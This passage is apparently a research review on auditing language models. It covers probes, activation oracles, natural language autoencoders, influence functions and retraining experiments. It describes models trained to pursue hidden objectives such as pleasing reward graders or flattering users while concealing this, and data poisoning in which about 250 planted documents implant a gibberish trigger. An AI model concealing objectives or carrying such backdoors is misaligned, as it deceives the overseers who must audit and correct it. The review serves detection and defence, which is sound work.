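This weakens one explanation for why models don't discount planted documents, which is that nothing inside the network distinguishes them from genuine ones. SDF happens after pretraining, so an implanted claim may be identifiable in the activations as recently learned. But a model may never have had reason to distrust recently learned claims, just as training on the SDF documents never rewarded it for heeding a disclaimer.

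The mark alone would also be weak evidence against a claim, because planted claims are rare. If one claim in a thousand is planted and the model learned only those late, fewer than 1% of the claims it flagged as late would be planted, even if it told early from late claims with 90% accuracy. The mark also can't replace a date, because developers usually shuffle pretraining text. A model may have trained on a report from 2019 after one from 2024, so the training order wouldn't show which is more current.

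### The words an activation leads to

A probe finds only what its labels ask for. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a list of words that an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. For an activation h at layer ℓ, the calculation is

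J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ is a table of slopes that shows how much a small change in each number at layer ℓ affects each number at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues average these slopes over a thousand prompts, so the table reflects the model's general tendencies rather than its behavior in one sentence. After J_ℓ is applied to the activations at layer ℓ, the function norm rescales the result, and the matrix W_U converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a pattern at layer 20 usually makes "false" more likely later on, "false" will rank high for that pattern, even when the model writes something else.

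In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words about prompt injection while the model was reading suspicious search results. Applying the lens to Gemini 3 could show whether the model represents search results from 2026 as fake before it calls them simulated in its written reasoning. However, the lens mainly covers concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

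Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to decode the activations of the one model they had trained to accept any claim in a "facts" tag. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "wrong", "untrue" or their Chinese equivalents. The table gives the average count across the middle layers at the end of the tag, before the model has written anything.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
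|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on a single claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on a single claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| One model for any claim | False | 0.013 |
| One model for any claim | True | 0.010 |

In the model trained on many claims, the lens detected almost no falsity in false claims that the model had never seen. The result was similar for an SDF model on the claim it was trained to believe. Sutradhar and Roger got the same result with new lenses fitted to the trained models, which they tried in case training had shifted the representations so that a lens fitted on the original model couldn't read them.

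A low count of falsity words does not prove belief. For plainly false statements in the system prompt but outside the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. So training had not only taught the models to accept what was in the tag, but also made them flag falsehoods less in the system prompt generally. The list of falsity words also had no terms for pretending or supposing. A model that treated the tag's contents as a hypothesis for the rest of the conversation could produce the same low count, and Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe had detected hypothetical scenarios, among other things.

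Before reinforcement learning, the readings also failed to predict which claims the model would keep when challenged. Their correlation with how often it kept a claim after two rebuttals was +0.03, indistinguishable from zero. After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, so the model more often abandoned claims with more falsity words in their readings. The lens is thus better at showing the difference between an untrained model and a trained one than at ranking a single model's beliefs.

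### Whether false training blurs the truth

Training on falsehoods might also change how a model represents unrelated truths. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with 40 simple statements, some true (the Great Wall of China is in China) and some false (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). It compared the average probability of truth that a probe assigned to the true statements with the average for the false ones, before and after further training of Llama-3 8B.

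| Further training | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False claims about baking | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| A false dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic that varies by place | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel bookings | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

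The post concludes that false facts in particular make truth less linearly separable (harder to divide from falsehood with a straight boundary). The last row counts against this, since ordinary maths problems shrank the gap about as much as the average false claim did. Unfamiliar material may be enough to cause the change. The effect persisted when the author fitted new probes after training, so it wasn't just caused by an old probe pointing in the wrong direction.

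The gap between the scores of true and false statements can shrink without making the two harder to separate. If every true statement scored 0.70 and every false one 0.03, a threshold of 0.5 would still sort them perfectly. This may be why *Social Priors* reports that finetuning did not degrade its truth probe, although it also used a larger model and different training. Researchers who want to know whether training on false statements makes true and false harder to separate should report AUROC as well as the gap, on far more than 40 statements.

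The same post measured how much implanting a claim changed the probe's readings for related claims. After training on the baking documents, the 8B model's reading for the target claim rose by 0.38, but its readings for claims that should have become more likely fell by 0.02 on average. In a 3B model, the readings for those related claims rose by 0.27, though readings for unrelated claims changed too. The 8B result seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that their models used implanted claims in other tasks. However, those models were larger, and a model can work out a consequence while answering a question even if a probe doesn't detect it beforehand.

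### The problem of the answer key

To check a probe for belief, researchers need examples where they already know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are hard to get. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. Labelling a case as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and wants, and they suspect that current models may sometimes have no definite beliefs or wants to identify.

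In their example, a stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect isn't trying to mislead anyone. Similarly, a model finetuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably just responding to a trigger. Trust has the same ambiguity. A model that answers more firmly after the word "Wikipedia" may have some estimate of how reliable Wikipedia is, or it may only have learned that confident sentences tend to follow the word.

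Prompts can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. A researcher might tell a model to act as though cakes bake at 450°F and label its answers as lies. But Smith and colleagues find that a prompt can sometimes seem to change what a model believes, in which case the answers would be honest. Standard probes classified the claims of Slocum and colleagues' prompted models as true. The probes might have missed a pretence, or the prompt might have changed the models' beliefs while it was in context. The probes' output can't show which happened, because their reliability in such cases is in doubt.

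Smith and colleagues consider using finetuned models as test cases, but argue that it is just as hard to establish what these models believe. They do see value in varying a model's situation slightly and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected if it held a given belief. Probes can then supplement the behavioural evidence.

Ground truth is easier to get for trust in a source than for belief, because researchers can control how reliable a source is. In the experiment with random tags, they chose which tag would be reliable. They would still have to show that the model had learned to rely on that tag, which they can measure by how much the model learns from new text with the tag.

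### Probes for trust in a source

Researchers have found signs that models trust sources that appear in the input. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) gave vision-language models the same six news articles under the mastheads of eight outlets, asked whether the source was credible, and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this difference ranged from 6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. If "Yes" and "No" were the only options, the probability of "Yes" would be 99.8% for the first and 1% for the second. The model's ranking of the outlets mostly matched professional ratings, although it placed the *Daily Mail* too high.

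Liao and Cao's first probe separated the four reputable outlets from the other four perfectly at every layer, even the first, where the network has barely begun to process its input. The probe had learned to recognize the outlets' names, so its accuracy was not evidence that the model represents trust. They then had a probe predict the credibility score of an outlet left out of its training, and this worked best at layer 19. When they copied activations between articles with different mastheads, the model's judgement began to change at the same depth. Pushing activations along the direction they had found also reduced the masthead's power to override an article's content by 41%, which is evidence that the model uses that direction.

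Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, kept a wrong answer the same and changed who endorsed it. One note attributed it to "the verified source", and another had the user claim to be an expert. They found a direction for each by comparing activations with and without the note, then removed it with

h' = h − (h · v) v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction lowered agreement with the wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user direction lowered them by 10.8 and 41.6. The model therefore seems to handle the two kinds of endorsement partly separately, although the notes also differed in wording. In Gemma 4, a direction tracked whether an endorsement was present but did not reliably control whether the model followed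 it.

Both studies concern a source that the model can see when it answers. Default trust concerns claims whose source is no longer in view. A probe for it would compare activations for the same claim after training on different sources:

w = mean(a | learned from a reliable source) − mean(a | learned from an unreliable source)

Researchers could build one by inventing 40 sources and giving half of them a good record and half a bad one. Each source would then make new claims about people the model has no information about. In a second copy of the model, the researchers would swap the claims between good and bad sources. Each claim would then come from a good source in one copy and a bad source in the other, so the truth of the claims couldn't explain a difference between good and bad sources. Schuster and colleagues used equally plausible claims in their prompts for a similar reason. When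 the researchers record activations, the question they give the model should name the person but not the source.

The sources would also have to match in style, in how often they appear and in when the model trains on them. Otherwise the probe could detect training order or familiarity instead of trust. Familiarity is a real concern because a study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), found that models relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Testing the probe on sources it wasn't trained on would show whether it had learned more than a list of names, which Liao and Cao's first probe had not.

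Confidence is harder to control for. If the model learns more from reliable sources, it will also be more confident in their claims, and a probe could succeed by detecting that confidence instead of trust. The researchers would need to compare claims in which the model is equally confident. They could perhaps do this by repeating the unreliable source's claims more often in training, but they would then need to check that the repetition hadn't created a new difference the probe could detect.

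Nobody appears to have published such a probe for sources a model saw in training. The closest attempt is the probe from the experiment with random tags, which worked only when the alias came before the tag. Even then, the probe identified the tag, and because the experiment used one word for each kind of source, it couldn't show whether the model represented reliability itself.

If a probe did work on new sources, researchers could push the model's activations along the probe's direction towards "unreliable", then ask about a claim from a reliable source. If the model uses what the probe measures, it should become less confident in the claim or more likely to look it up, while its answers about claims from its prompt should stay much the same. If nothing changed, the direction would be like the one in Gemma 4, which researchers could read but which did not control the answer.

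## Auditing where a model's beliefs came from

To probe a model's trust in a source, researchers need to have controlled its training. But an auditor usually gets a finished model, and the job is either discovery or tracing. In discovery, the auditor tries to find out what someone has taught the model, without knowing what to look for. In tracing, the auditor already has an answer from the model, such as 450°F or the wrong year, and looks for the training text that caused it.

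### Asking the model what it was taught

The easiest way to discover an implanted claim is to ask the model about it. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been finetuned on something false and asked them to guess what it was. One model, which had learned false claims about the ALS drug Relyvrio, replied that it was hard to say without details, but then listed areas where mistakes are common, beginning with ALS research and Relyvrio.

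These answers reflected salience, meaning how readily a subject comes up, and not doubt about what the model had learned. Models named the implanted subject about as often when the researchers said that the recent training had been on something true. With the tag and web pages that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) normally includes, a single question almost never got a model to name the subject. A four-turn conversation worked better, with a second model that didn't know the subject helping the first work out what it had learned.

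Asking models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs was also effective. They often answered with the implanted claim, but again this was because the question happened to match wording in the synthetic documents, which expressed surprise, and not because the models had insight into their own training. Slocum and colleagues advise removing such wording when building models for practice audits, because it makes the audit too easy.

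An auditor who also has the original model can look for implanted beliefs without questioning the finetuned model. Slocum and colleagues ran a small model on 2,000 passages of ordinary web text, before and after a version of SDF that left out the tag and the web pages, and averaged the difference in its activations. When they decoded this difference into words, many of the words concerned the implanted claim, although the passages did not. Adding more of the difference to the finetuned model's activations made it write text like its finetuning documents.

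These methods work because the training was recent and narrow. A myth learned in pretraining from hundreds of scattered pages would probably leave no such trace, and if those pages all stated the myth as common knowledge, the model would have no basis for calling it surprising.

### Blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up a game to test whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The study listed 52 preferences that all such graders supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this. Four teams who knew none of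 this then investigated the model. Three discovered that it was trying to please the graders. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

Four teams are a small sample, and they can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering every user. Some copies learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to disclose its behaviour, which made 56 models in total. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

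| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked only when a helper model generated many varied prompts for them. The agent did no better using the same techniques by itself than it did with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it.

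How a model had acquired its behaviour affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. When the agent could give the model raw text to continue, it found over 80% of the behaviours learned from documents, probably because continuing a document resembles the original training. For models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against disclosure, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An audit method tested only on SDF models may therefore look much better than it is.

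These rates also don't count false alarms. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any was right, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. Some tools made the problem worse. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating those. Agents that read Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as the others, and half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

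### Putting activations into words

On one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. This is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take an activation v from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word in the prompt:

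h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, so v keeps its direction but takes on the length of h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), the oracle continues from (3, 9). The rest of the prompt is a plain question, such as whether the text was positive. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers.

One of their tests is close to an audit of stored knowledge. They finetuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. When asked for details such as that person's favourite food, the oracles were right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The finetuned open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the oracles' errors may come partly from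 what the models had learned.

An oracle that is right 14% of the time would mislead an auditor who has no answer key. Oracles often guess wrong, and they answer anyway because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) makes a first attempt to measure an oracle's uncertainty by checking whether repeated samples agree.

A question can also put an idea into the oracle's answer. A natural language autoencoder avoids this because it gets no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ the average one, the score is

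1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the method on Marks and colleagues' model with the hidden motive, using an AI agent as the auditor. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with the autoencoder, compared with less than 3% when it had other interpretability tools instead. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the invented Oxford study. The autoencoder had not been trained on the documents about that study, but it began as a copy of the audited model and so had the same knowledge in its weights.

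The descriptions contain many false details. One quoted a line about wearing a white jacket from a text that had no such line. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text the model was reading against the text itself, but has no comparable way to check claims about what the model was doing with it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* discusses a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but no one can rule out that the model was representing dogs internally.

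Control cases give a rough idea of how often the method raises false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. They treat that 4% as noise and warn that a rate of 20% on some test would not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

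### From an answer to the documents behind it

In one case, the same tool helped trace a model's behavior to its finetuning data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions showed that, well before replying, the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker on very little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some finetuning examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the finetuning data and found such examples.

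An auditor without a good guess needs a way to rank documents by their effect. Influence functions estimate what would happen to an answer if one training document counted slightly more. With f as the log-probability of the answer and L(z) as the loss on document z,

influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This resembles the product of gradients that explained how a source tag could affect learning, but adds H, a table of how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. For example, a model might have two weights, with curvature 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and an answer that depends equally on both, so that ∇f is (1, 1). A document with gradient (−1, 0) has an influence of 1/4, and one with gradient (0, −1) has an influence of 1/0.5 = 2. The second document has eight times the influence because the rest of the training data only weakly constrains the second weight.

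Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a model with 52 billion weights. Because H would have more than 10²¹ entries for a model of that size, they replaced it with an approximation that treats each layer separately and uses much smaller tables. They also left out the attention layers and mostly compared documents already selected by a search that needed less compute. The formula assumes that training had converged and that the change in weighting is small, neither of which is quite true. Its rankings are therefore better for choosing documents to test in an experiment than for establishing what caused an answer.

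Repetition also makes influence harder to measure. In the earlier example, 57 encyclopedia pages state A. Deleting any one of them would barely change the model's answer, even if together they are the whole reason for it, so the auditor has to measure their influence as a group.

Text matching is faster. In 2025, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of training tokens within seconds for long passages that match a model's answer word for word. It works for the institute's OLMo models because their training data is public. OLMoTrace's developers caution that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. A common phrase such as "bake at 350°F" could match thousands of pages, and the search would miss a document that taught the model the fact in other words.

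### Replacing data and training again

The most direct way to test whether training data causes a behaviour is to change the data, retrain and see whether the behaviour changes. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team did this for date confusion, the tendency of Gemini models not to believe that it is 2026. They measured the confusion with 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026.

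The researchers suspected that finetuning caused the date confusion. They finetuned copies of Gemini 3 Flash's pretrained base model on the same 10,000 prompts, varying only the responses. The prompts came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without the problem. The copy trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion, though less than Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. The copy trained on Olmo's original responses did not, and responses from two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM, gave results similar to Olmo's.

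This narrows the explanation suggested earlier, that a model whose pretraining text stops before 2026 takes anything set in 2026 for fiction. All the copies had the same pretraining, so the missing years can't cause the confusion alone. Whether a model makes this mistake apparently also depends on its finetuning.

The team then mixed the two sets of responses. With random mixtures, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They also separated the prompts that mentioned dates, only about 5% to 10% of the total, from those that didn't.

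| Prompts that mention dates | Other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Yes |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
| Removed | Gemini's responses | Almost as much as with all of Gemini's responses |

The last row is surprising. An auditor who only removed the suspect examples would have concluded that they were harmless, although the first row shows that they are enough to cause the problem. Removing them leaves the model with no lesson about dates, and it seems to fill the gap with whatever fits the rest of Gemini's responses. Olmo's responses teach it something different. The researchers can't yet tell whether date confusion persists because it suits Gemini's general character or because milder examples remain in the data.

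Influence functions estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more or less weight. Lowering a document's weight is a small step towards removing it, so influence functions may underrate examples like these too. The result also matters for developers, who often fix models by deleting bad examples.

### A few hundred documents

Auditors could inspect training data before training, but a sample may miss the few documents that change a model's behavior. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, in which gibberish followed a rare trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The planted text was 0.00016% of the largest model's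 training data.

If the number of documents needed stays constant while the corpus grows, sampling becomes steadily less useful. A random sample of n documents from a corpus of N has a chance of

1 − (1 − 250/N)ⁿ

of including at least one of the 250. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest model's corpus has about 12 million of them and the largest model's about 260 million. A sample of 10,000 would include a planted document 19% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. To reach 95%, an auditor would have to read about 144,000 documents in the first case and 3.1 million in the second, and also recognize a planted document on sight.

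False beliefs may need more documents than this because other text in the corpus can contradict them. Many documents give the normal temperature for baking a cake, but only the planted ones show what to write after a nonsense phrase. SDF needed thousands of documents, and in Churina and colleagues' experiments the share of false texts mattered as well as the number. Much less text competes with a claim about an obscure person or a new chemical, so a few hundred documents might well be enough.

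Searching works far better than sampling if the auditor has some idea what to search for. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the auditing game, agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

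### A sample audit

Suppose a developer in October 2026 wants to audit a model with a December 2024 knowledge cutoff for the assumption that its data is current. The developer could test whether the model doesn't account for the time since its cutoff when it names the holder of a post. This is a better proposition than "The model thinks its data is current", which is too vague to test.

The auditor draws 200 posts at random and looks up who holds them now. Suppose 50 have changed hands. The sample is random because a model can only be expected to estimate how often posts change in general. A list of only recent changes would make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The auditor adds 100 facts that don't change, such as capital cities and boiling points, as controls.

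The next step is to measure the model's confidence by repeated sampling, first without a date in the prompt and then with today's date. Without a date, average confidence is 94% for the posts and 98% for the controls. With the date, the average for the posts should fall to about 70% (94% × 75%) if the model allows for the changes.

| Confidence with the date: posts | Controls | What the result would support |
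|---|---|---|
| 94% | 98% | The model makes no allowance for time |
| 70% | 98% | The model makes about the right allowance |
| 70% | 74% | The date makes the model hedge about everything |

The top row would support the proposition for direct questions. It wouldn't show why the model makes no allowance, since the model may never have connected the date with the posts.

To measure behaviour, the auditor gives the model a search tool and asks it to address a letter to each office-holder, without mentioning how old its information is. Tasks on the control facts show how often the model searches anyway. If it searches for most of the posts and few of the controls, it is treating the posts as doubtful, whatever confidence it states. If its stated confidence falls to 70% but it still addresses letters from memory, the drop has little effect on its behaviour.

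To check the model's activations, the auditor could run an autoencoder on the last token before each name and count the descriptions that mention outdated information. The rate for controls is the false-alarm rate. A rate of 20% for posts and 4% for controls would suggest that the model represents the risk, but 20% and 18% would not. If the model represents the risk but neither searches nor lowers its confidence, it is more likely failing to use the information than failing to represent it. This step takes a lot of compute. Training an autoencoder for an open model with 27 billion parameters took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

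When a model names a former office-holder as the current one, tracing the error to particular documents is awkward, because influence functions would only rank pages about that person and no document is at fault. The auditor can still look for what makes the model overlook the time since its cutoff. The model's confusion about dates suggests starting with the responses in its finetuning data about things that change.

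The auditor therefore has the developer finetune three copies of the pretrained model. The first is trained on the original responses. For the second, a new writer replaces the responses to questions about changeable facts with ones that take the date into account but don't name any new office-holders. For the third, the same writer instead replaces an equal number of randomly chosen responses, to show the effect of changing the writer alone. The auditor then repeats the tests on all three copies with 200 new posts, some in languages that the new responses didn't use.

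If only the copy with the targeted replacements falls to about 70% on the new posts, stays near 98% on the controls and searches more often, then the original responses were part of the cause and the change is fairly general. The pretraining text could still be another cause, since it may supply the assumption whenever finetuning doesn't teach otherwise. If the improvement appears only in questions worded like the new responses, the model has learned only a particular wording. If all three copies stay at 94%, either the cause is elsewhere or there were too few replacements, and this result isn't enough to determine which.

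### What an outsider can check

A journalist or regulator who can only use the finished product can still do the parts of this audit that involve asking the model questions and giving it tasks. They can sample answers repeatedly through any chat window, though this is slow. They can also estimate the model's training cutoff by turning off any search tool, asking about events month by month, and noting when the answers stop being right.

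The results apply to the product and not necessarily to the model. A hidden system prompt may supply the date, which may be why Gemini 2.5 gave the right year in one Google product and the wrong year in another. The developer may also change the product from week to week, so an outsider should record the date and settings of every test.

An outsider who lacks the model's weights can't read its activations or compute the influence of training examples, and one who lacks the training data can't retrain a model. Writing the start of a model's reply and having it continue raw text were among the most effective tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, but many chat products don't let users do either. Searching the public web can show that a false claim is common, but not that the developer trained on the pages containing it.

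An outsider can study the causes of an error by tracing the same error in a model with public training data, such as Olmo. If Olmo 3 gave the same outdated names, that would show that ordinary pretraining and finetuning can produce the error, but not that they did so in the closed model. Olmo also couldn't stand in for Gemini in a study of date confusion, because Gemini has that problem and Olmo doesn't.
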